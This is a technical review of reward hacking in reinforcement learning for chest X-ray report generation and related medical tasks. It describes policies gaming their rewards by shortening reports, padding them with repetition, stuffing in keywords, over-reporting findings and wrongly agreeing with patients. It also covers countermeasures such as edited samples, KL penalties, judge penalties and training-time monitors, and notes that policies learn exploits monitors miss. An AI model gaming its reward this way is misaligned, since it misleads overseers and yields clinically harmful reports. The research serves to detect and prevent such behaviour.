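Training on RadGraph F1 shortened the policy's reports to 93 characters, less than half their original length. That is enough for about three stock sentences, such as "The lungs are clear. Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax." Both CheXbert scores and GREEN fell well below those of the SFT model. Judged by these metrics alone, the run meets the stricter definition of reward hacking, in which the trained policy ends up worse than the one it started from.

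The RadGraph column reports the partial variant of the metric, which is looser than the complete variant used as the reward, where relations must also match. The rise from 19.0 to 20.1 therefore does not measure the rise in the reward, which was probably larger. On the partial variant, all three other policies beat the one trained on RadGraph F1.

A strict matching rule can make short reports optimal. As with label F1, an extra sentence raises the expected score only if its entities match with an average probability above $F_1/2$. Suppose the reference has 20 entities and the policy can write up to four sentences of five entities each. The entities in these sentences match 60%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the time under a strict rule, and 80%, 50%, 40% and 30% of the time under a looser one.

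| Sentences written | Expected F1, strict rule | Expected F1, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

With the strict rule, the best policy stops after two sentences. It keeps the sentences with the most predictable wording, which are mostly statements that a finding is absent. Descriptions of abnormalities vary more, so they match less often, which would explain why the label scores fell so far. The numbers in this example are invented, and the published averages do not show which statements the policy dropped.

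*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses a softer version of the RadGraph F1 reward. It averages the simple, partial and complete variants, so an entity with the wrong relations still earns some reward, and combines this average with three other rewards, two of them based on CheXbert labels. RadCliQ also combines RadGraph F1 with other metrics. RadGraph F1 carries more than a third of RadCliQ's weight, yet reports in the run that used RadCliQ as the reward shrank by only 17% and improved on every metric. In UniRG's ablations, a combination of metrics also worked better than single metrics.

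Policies outside radiology have also learned to write less. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model that answered biomedical questions from retrieved documents, with a language model checking its claims against the evidence. Average answers shrank from 394 characters to 130, because making fewer claims left fewer for the evidence to contradict. A penalty on very short answers brought the average back up to 216 characters, but the policy then stopped searching for evidence in 98% of samples. A small bonus for searching fixed this but undid part of the gain in length.

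Gundersen and colleagues trained only once with each reward, so a repeat of their RadGraph run might end at a different output length. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), output length changed differently in each of three runs of the same experiment, which trained a model to write records for checking X-ray reports. Two runs lengthened the records from just over 400 tokens to about 500 and 600. In the third, the records shrank to 167 tokens at step 33 and were back at 414 by step 40. The RadGraph run's 15-point fall in micro F1 is harder to attribute to chance, because every other reward raised micro F1 by at least 7 points.

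### GREEN and reports that repeat themselves

In a study first posted in October 2024, Hein and colleagues found the opposite problem. They trained CheXagent on preference pairs for about 80,000 examples, with either GREEN or BERTScore as the judge that chose the pairs. They tried five algorithms:

- DPO, the standard method.
- LC-DPO, which adds a term to control length.
- IPO, which changes DPO's loss to reduce overfitting.
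- KTO, which needs only single reports marked as desirable or undesirable.
- ORPO, which adds a penalty on rejected reports to ordinary supervised training.

With GREEN as the judge, the team searched over each algorithm's settings and kept those that scored best on validation data. The table shows the resulting reports' average length in words. CheXagent's reports averaged 55.8 words before this training, and the radiologists' averaged 58.4.

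| Algorithm | Settings chosen by GREEN | Settings chosen by length-controlled GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| LC-DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

When the team read the longer reports, they found that most of the extra text was repetition, either word for word or in meaning. If the judge counts a repeated finding as a new match, repetition raises GREEN without removing any error. To counter this, Hein and colleagues defined length-controlled GREEN:

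$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(v,\,1)}$$

Here $v$ is the number of words in the generated report divided by the number in the reference.

Suppose the generated report and the reference both have 50 words, and the judge counts two matches and two significant errors. GREEN and LC-GREEN are then both 0.5. Repeating the two correct sentences adds 20 words and could raise GREEN to 4/6, or 0.67. But the report is now 1.4 times as long as the reference, so LC-GREEN falls to 0.48. If the repeated sentences are short denials that add only 10 words, LC-GREEN rises to 0.56, so repetition still improves the score. The formula also doesn't penalise padding until the report reaches the reference's length, and it penalises a thorough report when the radiologist was brief.

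Both columns of the table come from the same preference pairs, because rebuilding the pairs with LC-GREEN would have taken too much computation. LC-GREEN changed only the choice of settings. For LC-DPO, selecting with plain GREEN led to a length penalty ten times weaker than selecting with LC-GREEN. Much of the harm from GREEN's flaw therefore occurred after training, when the team also used GREEN to decide which model was best.

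The preferred reports in the pairs were only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones (56.3 words versus 52.7). DPO amplified this difference, making the model's reports two and a half times as long as before. DPO never scores new reports from the model during training, so nothing in the process checked this growth.

Choosing settings with LC-GREEN reduced the padding but did not remove it. On CheXpert Plus, which comes from a different hospital, the DPO model's GREEN score was 29.9% higher than CheXagent's, but its LC-GREEN score was only 9.7% higher. On MIMIC-CXR, where the team had tuned the settings, the gains were 30.6% in GREEN and 20.5% in LC-GREEN.

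The team also used DPO to train CheXagent-2, a stronger and smaller successor. Its reports grew from 46.8 to 60.9 words when the team chose the settings using plain GREEN. The reports were initially shorter than the radiologists' and ended up about the same length, so this growth may have been partly a correction.

### A cheaper judge with better label scores

Hein and colleagues had used GREEN to choose the pairs, so they measured clinical improvement with CheXbert, which neither judge used. The table gives macro and then micro F1 over the 14 labels, in percent, on the MIMIC-CXR test set.

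| Model and algorithm | GREEN as judge | BERTScore as judge |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent before preference training | 38.9, 50.9 | 38.9, 50.9 |
| DPO | 41.5, 54.1 | 42.5, 56.1 |
| LC-DPO | 37.6, 52.1 | 42.3, 56.3 |
| IPO | 39.0, 52.9 | 43.1, 57.0 |
| KTO | 40.7, 55.0 | 44.0, 58.0 |
| ORPO | 41.4, 55.0 | 42.4, 56.7 |
| CheXagent-2 before preference training | 44.6, 57.8 | 44.6, 57.8 |
| CheXagent-2 with DPO | 45.8, 59.7 | 43.0, 59.7 |

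For CheXagent, BERTScore was a better judge than GREEN with all five algorithms, although it is a general-purpose measure of text similarity. Hein and colleagues suggest that training overoptimised GREEN more. A simpler reason may be that BERTScore was slightly better at picking the report with the right labels from four reports by the same model. In the preference pairs chosen by BERTScore, micro F1 was 19.2 points higher for the preferred reports than for the rejected ones, compared with 16.2 points in the pairs chosen by GREEN.

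The advantage did not carry over to CheXagent-2, even though its BERTScore pairs also had the larger gap. Micro F1 was the same with either judge, while macro F1 fell with BERTScore and rose slightly with GREEN. More seriously, with BERTScore as the judge, CheXagent-2's F1 fell from 0.284 to 0.066 for pneumonia and from 0.235 to 0.127 for consolidation, while it improved for common findings such as an enlarged heart and effusions. With GREEN, F1 for pneumonia rose to 0.325, though F1 for fractures fell from 0.330 to 0.255. Because micro F1 pools all label decisions, it can rise even when a model nearly stops identifying a disease that needs treatment.

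Another experiment suggests how BERTScore can reward typical wording. Gulluk and colleagues sampled several reports for each image and kept the one whose sentences were closest to those in the training reports. The selection used neither the image nor the patient's reference report, yet it raised BERTScore by an average of 16.4% over picking a report at random, in a test that included three closed commercial models. Typical reports may also be correct more often, so the gain may partly reflect accuracy, but a policy could earn some of it by using wording closer to the average radiologist's.

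A radiologist's review of CheXalign's output favoured GREEN. One board-certified radiologist marked correct and incorrect statements in 18 reports, six for each of three patients. For the second patient, whose reference report listed no abnormality, CheXagent-2 trained with BERTScore as the judge reported a mild partial collapse at the base of the right lung, and CheXagent trained the same way described a slight opacity there. The GREEN-trained version of CheXagent-2 avoided these errors, but it ruled out a pneumothorax twice and an effusion twice. The team had already chosen its settings with LC-GREEN, so length control had not removed all the repetition. Three patients are too few to overturn the label scores, but the review did find repetition that the labels miss, because CheXbert F1 stays the same however often a report repeats a correct denial.

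### The case for BLEU-4

For REVA-PO (July 2026), Guo and colleagues considered three rewards and chose BLEU-4. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 MIMIC-CXR examples for nine passes, with four reports per image. The clinical scores in the table come from comparing labels produced by the rule-based CheXpert labeller.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Precision | Recall | CheXpert F1 |
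|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.281 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.293 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 |
| CheXpert F1 | Training collapsed early | – | – | – | – |

Using BLEU-4 as the reward also raised RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246. It therefore improved two clinical metrics that were not part of the reward, while the reward that directly measured label accuracy failed.

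Guo and colleagues blame the collapse on the wide variation of CheXpert F1 within groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO rescales the rewards in every group to the same spread. The effect of the variation depends on whether it reflects real differences between reports or only changes in phrasing that flip a label. The set-up was also fragile in general, since the BLEU-4 run collapsed too when the team removed the KL penalty.

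To explain why BLEU-4 worked, the team measured how often it agreed with CheXpert F1 about which reports to reinforce. Before reinforcement learning, the advantages computed from the two scores had the same sign for 75.6% of reports, and the scores chose the same best report in 61.9% of groups, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four reports. After training, these figures rose to 80.5% and 78.2%. BLEU-4 is a poor absolute measure of clinical quality, but GRPO needs only a ranking of similar reports on the same image, and there BLEU-4 agreed with CheXpert F1 more often than not. The rise after training is harder to interpret because groups of identical reports may count as agreement, and training often makes samples more alike.

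### The word-salad report

Guo and colleagues give an example in which RadGraph F1 scores a garbled report above a readable one. The reference describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart and intact bones. One candidate report conveys the same findings in ordinary sentences and scores 0.500. The other begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and scores 0.750. BLEU reverses the ranking, with 0.167 for the readable report and 0.029 for the garbled one.

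The nonsense report benefits from two weaknesses. The extractor finds entities even in text that no reader would accept, and the metric penalises synonyms. The sound report loses matches because it uses "cardiac silhouette" and "osseous" where the reference uses "heart size" and "bony", while the nonsense report uses the reference's words.

Guo and colleagues appear to have constructed this report themselves. They do not say that a policy wrote it, and the model trained on RadGraph F1 improved slightly on BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and label accuracy, which would have been impossible if it had been writing strings of repeated keywords. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, and a model that has just finished SFT would almost never produce such text. The example proves that the metric can be exploited, but this policy did not learn to do so. The incomplete sentences that Parres and colleagues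 saw may be a milder version of the same exploit.

### What else could explain the BLEU-4 result

Three other features of REVA-PO may have contributed to its clinical gains.

**Disease labels in the prompt.** A separate classifier predicts which of the 14 conditions are present, and the model receives the positive ones as candidate findings. A positive prediction could raise the probability of a doubtful finding above the 50% threshold that an overlap reward sets. Without the supervised stage that introduced these labels, F1 after reinforcement learning was 0.446 instead of 0.506. Much of the final accuracy therefore depended on the classifier, and a BLEU-4 reward might help less in a model without one.

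The team discarded reference reports of fewer than 30 tokens from the training data. Very short reports are often stock descriptions of a normal X-ray, and copying them earns an especially high overlap reward. Removing them reduces the model's incentive to describe every X-ray as normal.

The team scored the model on validation data after each pass and, every three passes, reset the policy to its best-scoring checkpoint. The validation score included RadGraph F1, which could favour clinically better checkpoints, but gave it a weight of only 0.1, compared with 1 for each text metric. If the same score is calculated from the final test results, using the six text metrics the team reports, RadGraph F1 contributes less than 2% of the total.

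The first two features also apply to the RadGraph run, assuming it used the same pipeline, so they don't easily explain why BLEU-4 did better. The third might, because choosing checkpoints by a validation score made almost entirely of text overlap would keep progress made under a BLEU-4 reward but could discard progress made under a RadGraph reward. It would be fairer to choose checkpoints with a metric unrelated to either reward.

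### Rewarding labels, then restoring the prose

Lu and colleagues used their DEER framework to train a 3-billion-parameter model on CheXbert F1 without a collapse. They compared three ways of combining label accuracy with BLEU-2, which had a weight of 0.25 whenever the reward included it.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
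| Label F1 only | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Label F1 and BLEU-2 throughout | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| Label F1 first, then both | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Training with the label reward alone halved BLEU-4, because that reward did not encourage the policy to match the radiologists' wording. Adding BLEU-2 in a second phase raised BLEU-4 to slightly above its SFT level without lowering F1. Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the rewards from the start forces the model to trade accuracy for style. The F1 values of the three trained models differ by at most 0.006, which is too little to support that claim without repeated runs, though the effect on BLEU-4 is much clearer.

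BLEU-2 has more influence than its weight suggests. In 16.9% of groups on DEER's selected data, every report earned the same label reward, so BLEU-2 alone determined the advantages. In the other groups, the label score usually dominated. This may explain how a text reward could repair the prose without undoing the diagnostic gains.

The probability above which a model gains by mentioning a doubtful finding is about 25% for a label F1 near 0.5 and at least 50% for text overlap. The precision and recall figures fit these thresholds. Lu and colleagues' label reward raised recall by 23 points and precision by less than 5, while the BLEU-4 reward in REVA-PO raised precision by 4.3 points and recall by 2.4. The models and labellers differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Lu and colleagues' label reward also led to mild over-reporting. The number of positive labels per reference label, estimated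 as for OraPO, rose from 0.9 after SFT to 1.3.

### Equal label scores, different reports

DEER also shows how much a label score can miss. The table compares plain GRPO with GRPO that gives diagnostic words more weight. The weighted version's 20% sample consists mainly of images on which the SFT model's diagnoses varied.

| Method | Training data | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
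| Plain GRPO | 100% | 0.507 | 0.261 | 0.246 | 0.074 |
| Plain GRPO | 20% | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.262 | 0.089 |
| Weighted | 100% | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.289 | 0.125 |
| Weighted | 20% | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.231 | 0.097 |

The two weighted models have the same label F1, but the one trained on less data scores 17% lower on GREEN and 20% lower on RadGraph F1. Its GREEN score is the lowest of the four models, while the model with the lowest label F1 has the second-highest GREEN score. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower text-overlap scores to the sample's less varied wording, but this doesn't fully explain the drop in GREEN, which should give credit for a correct paraphrase. The model may have become less accurate about details outside the 14 labels, such as location and severity. The paper's main claim, that a fifth of the data is enough, holds for the rewarded metric but not for GREEN or RadGraph F1.

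### Why the same reward gave different results

Training with RadGraph F1 as the reward made RadVLM's reports worse but slightly improved Guo and colleagues' model. REVA-PO's KL penalty had a weight between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with 0.01 for RadVLM-GRPO, so REVA-PO kept its policy much closer to the SFT model. REVA-PO also returned to the best validation checkpoint, which would have reversed a slide towards very short reports because BLEU penalises them heavily. The variant of RadGraph F1 may also matter, since looser matching would give the model less reason to drop sentences. No experiment has changed these features one at a time.

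Label rewards were similarly inconsistent. Training with CheXpert F1 as the reward collapsed in REVA-PO, while training with CheXbert F1 was stable in DEER and MRG-R1. The labellers differ, and DEER used twice as many samples per image. A result for one reward therefore reflects the whole training setup, including the starting model, the KL penalty and the rule for choosing checkpoints.

A text-overlap reward did well in both studies that compared it with RadGraph F1, but the policies in both studies had already learned radiologists' phrasing. MRG-R1's experiments started from a model that had not learned this phrasing, and an overlap reward lowered its CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR.

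### Observed and constructed exploits

An exploit that a trained policy discovered is stronger evidence than a report that a researcher wrote to fool a metric. Some reward designs are open to exploits that nobody has reported. For example, *DobicVLM* uses a checklist of anatomical terms in its reward, so a policy could stuff its reports with those terms. The reward's length limit would do little to discourage this, since exceeding the limit by 100 units lowers the reward by only about 0.03 out of a possible 1.

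The exploits also differed in how much harm they did. Shortening reports lowered every held-out clinical score in RadVLM-GRPO. Padding reports mainly wasted the reader's time, and CheXagent's label accuracy still rose with most algorithms once the team chose settings that limited padding. Over-reporting came with a higher F1, so whether it counts as an exploit depends on how many false findings a radiologist would accept to avoid missing a real one.

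| Exploit | Reward | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening | RadGraph F1, complete variant | Observed: 207 to 93 characters | Gundersen and colleagues |
| Shortening | Checker of claims in biomedical answers | Observed: 394 to 130 characters | *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* |
| Padding by repetition | GREEN | Observed: 55.8 to 140.2 words with DPO | Hein and colleagues |
| Keyword stuffing | RadGraph F1 | Apparently constructed: nonsense scored 0.750, a sound report 0.500 | Guo and colleagues |
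| Keyword stuffing | Bonus for medical keywords | One published example from early training | HiMed-RL |
| Keyword stuffing | Checklist of anatomical terms | Possible under the formula, not reported | *DobicVLM* |
| Over-reporting | CheXbert F1 | Observed, mild: about 1.3 positive labels per reference label | Lu and colleagues |
| Over-reporting | Fact-based score that favours recall | Observed: about 2.4 positive labels per reference label | OraPO |

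## Preventing and containing reward hacking

These exploits have different causes, so no single countermeasure prevents them all. The training data is a natural place to start, because a policy can earn a good average reward by writing stock normal reports even when the scoring formula has no obvious flaw.

### Why a stock normal report pays

The rewards in this table are invented for illustration, on the assumption that a stock normal report earns full reward on a normal study and a small reward on an abnormal one, for the findings it correctly rules out.

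| Way of writing | Normal study | Abnormal study | Average if 70% are normal | Average if 50% are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the stock normal report | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Tries to name abnormalities but reads images poorly | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Names abnormalities and reads images well | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

A policy gets the highest reward by reading the image well, but a policy that is weak at the start of training loses reward when it tries to read the image. Balancing the data removes that loss in this example.

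GRPO compares reports on the same image, so on an abnormal study it rewards a report that attempts to describe the abnormality over the stock report. But a policy that can't tell normal studies from abnormal ones changes its behaviour on both. Because GRPO scales every group's rewards to the same spread, the 70% of groups where the stock report scores higher outweigh the 30% where it doesn't. Once every sample for an image is the same stock report, the rewards are equal and learning stops.

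In *EditGRPO*, Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, without SFT first. The model often fell back on generic "no finding" statements, and its reward soon levelled off. They attribute this to the data, in which they say normal studies vastly outnumber abnormal ones. That isn't true of CheXpert Plus, but individual findings have the same imbalance, since most are absent from most images.

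Supervised training can produce the same collapse. After SFT on IU-Xray alone, the model had a CheXbert F1 of 0 on a set of five common diseases, yet its micro F1 over all 14 labels was 0.525. "No Finding" is one of the 14 labels, so a model that calls every X-ray normal still scores well on micro F1. The model's macro F1 was 0.050, which is what a model would get with an F1 of 0.70 on one label and 0 on the other 13.

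More varied training data helps a great deal. A model trained with SFT on MIMIC-CXR, which has about 60 times as many training reports as IU-Xray, reached a micro F1 of 0.258 on the five diseases when tested on IU-Xray. The best reinforcement-learning method trained on IU-Xray alone reached 0.084.

Extra reward for rare findings is less promising. In a small experiment on IU-Xray, adding such a bonus to a combined reward lowered macro F1 from 0.061 to 0.055, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues give extra weight to diagnostic words, but this also can't help if none of the samples mentions the finding.

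### Correcting sampled reports during training

EditGRPO adds the missing finding to the group. For each image, the policy writes five reports, and a program makes a corrected copy of each, so the group has ten. The program extracts the medical entities from the sampled report and the reference report, notes whether each is present or absent, and matches entities with similar embeddings. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

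1. If a sentence contradicts the reference about whether something is present, replace it with the reference's sentence.
2. If a sentence contains an entity that the reference doesn't support, replace it with a sufficiently similar reference sentence.
3. If no reference sentence is similar enough, delete the unsupported sentence.
4. If the reference mentions an entity that the report leaves out, add that reference sentence at the end.

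Report A contains the sentence "No pleural effusion", but the patient has a small right effusion. The first rule replaces that sentence with "Small right pleural effusion" and leaves the other two unchanged. The group now contains two reports that differ only in that sentence, and the correct one should earn more reward. Even if all five original samples contain the same error, GRPO has a correct example to reinforce.

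EditGRPO's reward is the sum of RadGraph F1, CheXbert micro F1 and RaTEScore. Like the variant Dr. GRPO, it doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. The table gives results on MIMIC-CXR. Its last column averages seven scores, four of which are versions of CheXbert F1.

| Training | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without SFT | 0.138 | 0.097 | 0.091 | 0.268 | 0.174 |
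| SFT only | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.294 | 0.358 | 0.440 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.350 | 0.423 |
| SFT, then Dr. GRPO | 0.547 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.363 | 0.453 |
| SFT, then EditGRPO | 0.559 | 0.367 | 0.284 | 0.383 | 0.472 |

EditGRPO's average score was 0.049 higher than plain GRPO's, but 0.030 of that gain came with the switch to Dr. GRPO, before any editing. The edits helped more when the division by the standard deviation was kept, raising the average from 0.423 to 0.461 and giving the highest macro F1 of all, 0.379. Editing and the switch to Dr. GRPO therefore seem to address partly the same problem. GREEN is the most useful metric for judging the edits because it was not part of the reward, and its rise from 0.363 to 0.383 was statistically significant.

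The first row also shows that GREEN can miss a collapse. The model without SFT had about a quarter of the SFT model's micro F1 but three-quarters of its GREEN score, probably because GREEN counts each correct normal statement as a match.

Small edits worked better than large ones. Rewriting the whole report made training unstable and lowered the average to 0.438, below that of SFT alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how far the rewritten text was from what the policy would generate.

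The model trained on MIMIC-CXR also improved on IU-Xray, where its average score rose from 0.403 with SFT to 0.416 with Dr. GRPO and 0.435 with EditGRPO. The published gain on PadChest-GR is larger but less reliable. Six of the SFT model's seven scores there are identical to a different model's scores in another of the paper's tables, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

EditGRPO treats the reference report as the truth, so if the model correctly mentions an old rib fracture that the radiologist left out, the third rule deletes the sentence and the report without it earns a higher reward. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the rules may miss paraphrases and differences in severity.

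### Staying near the starting model

Better data and edited samples give the policy something useful to learn, but over a long training run it can still drift into text that the reward scores inaccurately. REVA-PO, which Guo and colleagues trained with a BLEU-4 reward, has two safeguards against this drift.

The first is a KL penalty whose weight differs from report to report. For each sampled report, the program measures how uncertain the frozen reference model was about the next token, averaged over the report, and rescales this within the group to a number $h$ between 0 and 1. With the settings for MIMIC-CXR, the weight is

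$$\beta_i = \begin{cases} 0.10 - 0.05\,h & \text{if the report scored above the group's average} \\ 0.10 + 0.02\,h & \text{if it scored below} \end{cases}$$

When the reference model was very uncertain about a report, the report gets a weight of 0.05 if it is good and 0.12 if it is poor, so the policy can move more freely towards the good one. The calculation added 1.9% to the time per step and 3.9% to peak memory.

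The second safeguard resets both the policy and the reference model to the best validation checkpoint every three passes through the data. This returns the KL penalty to zero and lets training continue from the best point so far. Some other methods update the reference model continuously by averaging in the policy's recent weights. Guo and colleagues object that if the policy has begun to exploit the reward, averaging carries the exploit into the reference model, and the penalty stops opposing it.

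The table shows what happened on MIMIC-CXR when they removed each part.

| Version | BLEU-4 | CheXpert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.474 | 0.220 |
| Full REVA-PO | 0.143 | 0.506 | 0.246 |
| Same KL weight for every report | 0.138 | 0.484 | 0.239 |
| No KL penalty | 0.132 | 0.463 | 0.235 |
| No resets | 0.134 | 0.481 | 0.241 |

Without the KL penalty, the average reward fell towards zero early in training. Without resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps. The scores in the table are too high for a collapsed model, so they presumably come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. The version without a KL penalty ended with a higher BLEU-4, the rewarded score, than the starting model, but a lower CheXpert F1, which measures label accuracy. The paper gives only one result for each version, which makes the smaller differences hard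 to interpret.

A KL penalty slows drift, but it can't correct a wrong reward. Under ROUGE-L, the false Report A scores 0.84 and the correct Report B scores 0.17. Training to the optimal policy under the penalty makes A more likely relative to B by a factor of $e^{0.67/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The factor is 1.95 when $\beta$ is 1 and 1.07 when $\beta$ is 10. A larger $\beta$ brings the factor closer to 1 but never to 1, and it weakens the effect of correct rewards just as much.

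REVA-PO's variable weight could even make reward hacking worse. An unusual report with an undeserved high score would receive the lightest penalty, because it scores above average and the reference model is likely to be uncertain about it. The resets protect only against exploits that lower the validation score, which in REVA-PO consists almost entirely of text overlap.

### Penalties for vague and contradictory diagnoses

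When the reward itself is wrong, developers have to change it. Length-controlled GREEN and DEER's two-phase reward each fix one known flaw, while combined rewards limit how much a policy can gain from any single metric. Developers can also describe an exploit to the judge and penalise it directly.

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, did this for pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Their model reads a written case, lists up to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and requests further tests. A larger language model checks whether the correct diagnosis is on the list. If it is in position $i$ of a list of $n$, the reward is

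$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the credit on the top of the list. With $\tau = 0.8$, the value used before test results arrive, a correct diagnosis earns 1 if it is the only one listed, 0.715 at the head of a list of five and 0.713 at the head of a list of ten. Extending a list of five to ten therefore costs almost nothing.

The policy exploited this reward in two ways. It added rare diseases to every case because they could occasionally match, and some of these contradicted facts such as the patient's sex. It also gave diagnoses so broad that the judge accepted them as matches for many diseases.

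Hua and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to catch both false and vague diagnoses. If a list of candidate diagnoses includes a disease that doesn't exist or clearly contradicts the true diagnosis, the whole list loses its diagnostic reward and incurs a penalty of 0.3. To detect vagueness, the judge also sees the alternatives that doctors considered for the same case. A candidate that fits most of these alternatives is too broad and triggers the same penalty. In a chest X-ray report, "abnormality in the right lung" would fail such a test because it fits pneumonia, a tumour and a collapsed lobe.

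There is little evidence for these penalties, because the ablations change the formula for $R$ but never remove the penalties. They do show that the reward strongly affects list length. When any match earned 1 regardless of position, the lists averaged 9.56 diagnoses out of the permitted ten, compared with 7.39 under the final reward. Only 384 of the 959 training cases included a list of alternatives, so the vagueness test could not work fully on the rest.

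In one published case, the model still gave a vague list of diagnoses after training. The patient had Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels, but this was not among the model's ten initial suggestions. Eight of them began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor", which could describe many cancers, and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is a benign growth that doesn't spread.

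Such penalties cover only exploits that someone has already noticed, and they depend on a judge that can recognise those exploits. When Hua and colleagues tried a smaller judge to save time, it made serious counting errors and wrong decisions.

### Finding a judge's mistakes before training

A team could look for such flaws before the main run by having experts score some outputs and comparing their scores with the judge's. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) studied which outputs the experts should score. If the judge overrates something the model rarely writes, a small sample of the model's current outputs will probably miss it, and training will then make it common.

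They prove a bound on how much quality the final model loses because of the judge's remaining errors:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{C\,V}{2\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $V$ is the variance of the repaired judge's remaining error over the kind of outputs the experts scored. $C$ is large if the experts were unlikely to see some output that training could make common. The method, called envelope sampling, keeps the worst-case value of $C$ as low as possible. It first trains a trial model against the unrepaired judge, which exposes the judge's weaknesses. The experts then score outputs from the trial model, with extra weight on those to which it assigns low probability. The proof assumes that the judge's scores are never too far from the experts' scores, which a team usually can't verify.

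In the main experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. Because the judge gave credit for recorded vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, a model could raise its score by inventing them. A stronger language model acted as the expert and scored eight notes, and another language model rewrote the judge's instructions in response. The team then trained the note-writing model with DPO using the revised judge.

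| Notes that the expert scored | Final notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

With ordinary samples, the rewritten instructions only reduced or capped the score for invented vital signs, whereas with envelope samples they gave any invention the lowest score. Completeness rose in both cases, so the original judge would have rated both models favorably.

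Envelope sampling prevented harm but hardly improved quality over the untrained model. The expert was a language model, and the test covered only 16 conversations. Dandapanthula and colleagues also found that scoring unweighted samples from the trial model works well enough when the judge overrates all the bad outputs to a similar degree. For report generation, the simplest version would be to do a short trial run against the planned reward, then have a radiologist review the reports it produces.

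### Monitoring for exploits during training

Some exploits will appear only in the main run. A monitor is a second scoring system that checks each sampled output for signs of exploitation, so that training can penalise or discard that output. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitors with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, repeating each experiment ten times.

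In one medical chat task, each patient's question suggests a diagnosis, and half of these diagnoses are wrong. An answer earns 1 if it agrees with a physician's reference and 0.5 if it wrongly agrees with the patient. Always agreeing with the patient would therefore earn an average of 0.75, so the reward strongly encourages agreement in a model that is often wrong on its own.

The team compared two kinds of monitor. One was a language-model judge. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. In its basic form the probe did not reduce wrongful agreement at all, and the judge reduced it only partly. They then made several changes:

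- They lowered the threshold so that the monitor flagged more answers, at the cost of more false alarms.
- They replaced some hard questions with easier ones, so that honest answers earned reward more often.
- They used a more capable judge.
- With the probe, they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them.

With these changes, wrongful agreement was 22.4 percentage points lower with the probe and 23.2 points lower with the judge than in unmonitored training. Both rates matched that of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

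Easier problems also reduced reward hacking in a separate programming task with no monitor, where 60% of runs on easy problems ended in reward hacking, compared with all runs on hard ones. The same reasoning supports a thorough SFT stage for report generation, because a policy that can already name some findings correctly gains less reward from a shortcut.

A monitor is another proxy, and Wong and colleagues found that policies can learn exploits that it fails to flag. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. The improvements also varied by task. In a biography-writing task where the model could earn reward by inventing facts, the improved judge cut the exploit by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The team knew each loophole in advance, which made the monitors easier to design and test than they would be for an unknown exploit.

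A simple program could do part of the monitoring for radiology reports. For example, it could flag repeated sentences or comparisons with an earlier scan that the model never received.

### Warning signs

Gundersen and colleagues recognised the RadGraph F1 exploit because the reports were very short and other metrics did not improve. Both signs are easy to track during a run, as are most of those below.

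| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The reward rises while a held-out clinical metric stalls or falls | Return to the last checkpoint before they diverged, and read the reports whose reward rose most |
| Average report length moves far from the SFT model's | Look for dropped findings or repetition, then add a length term or combine the reward with other metrics |
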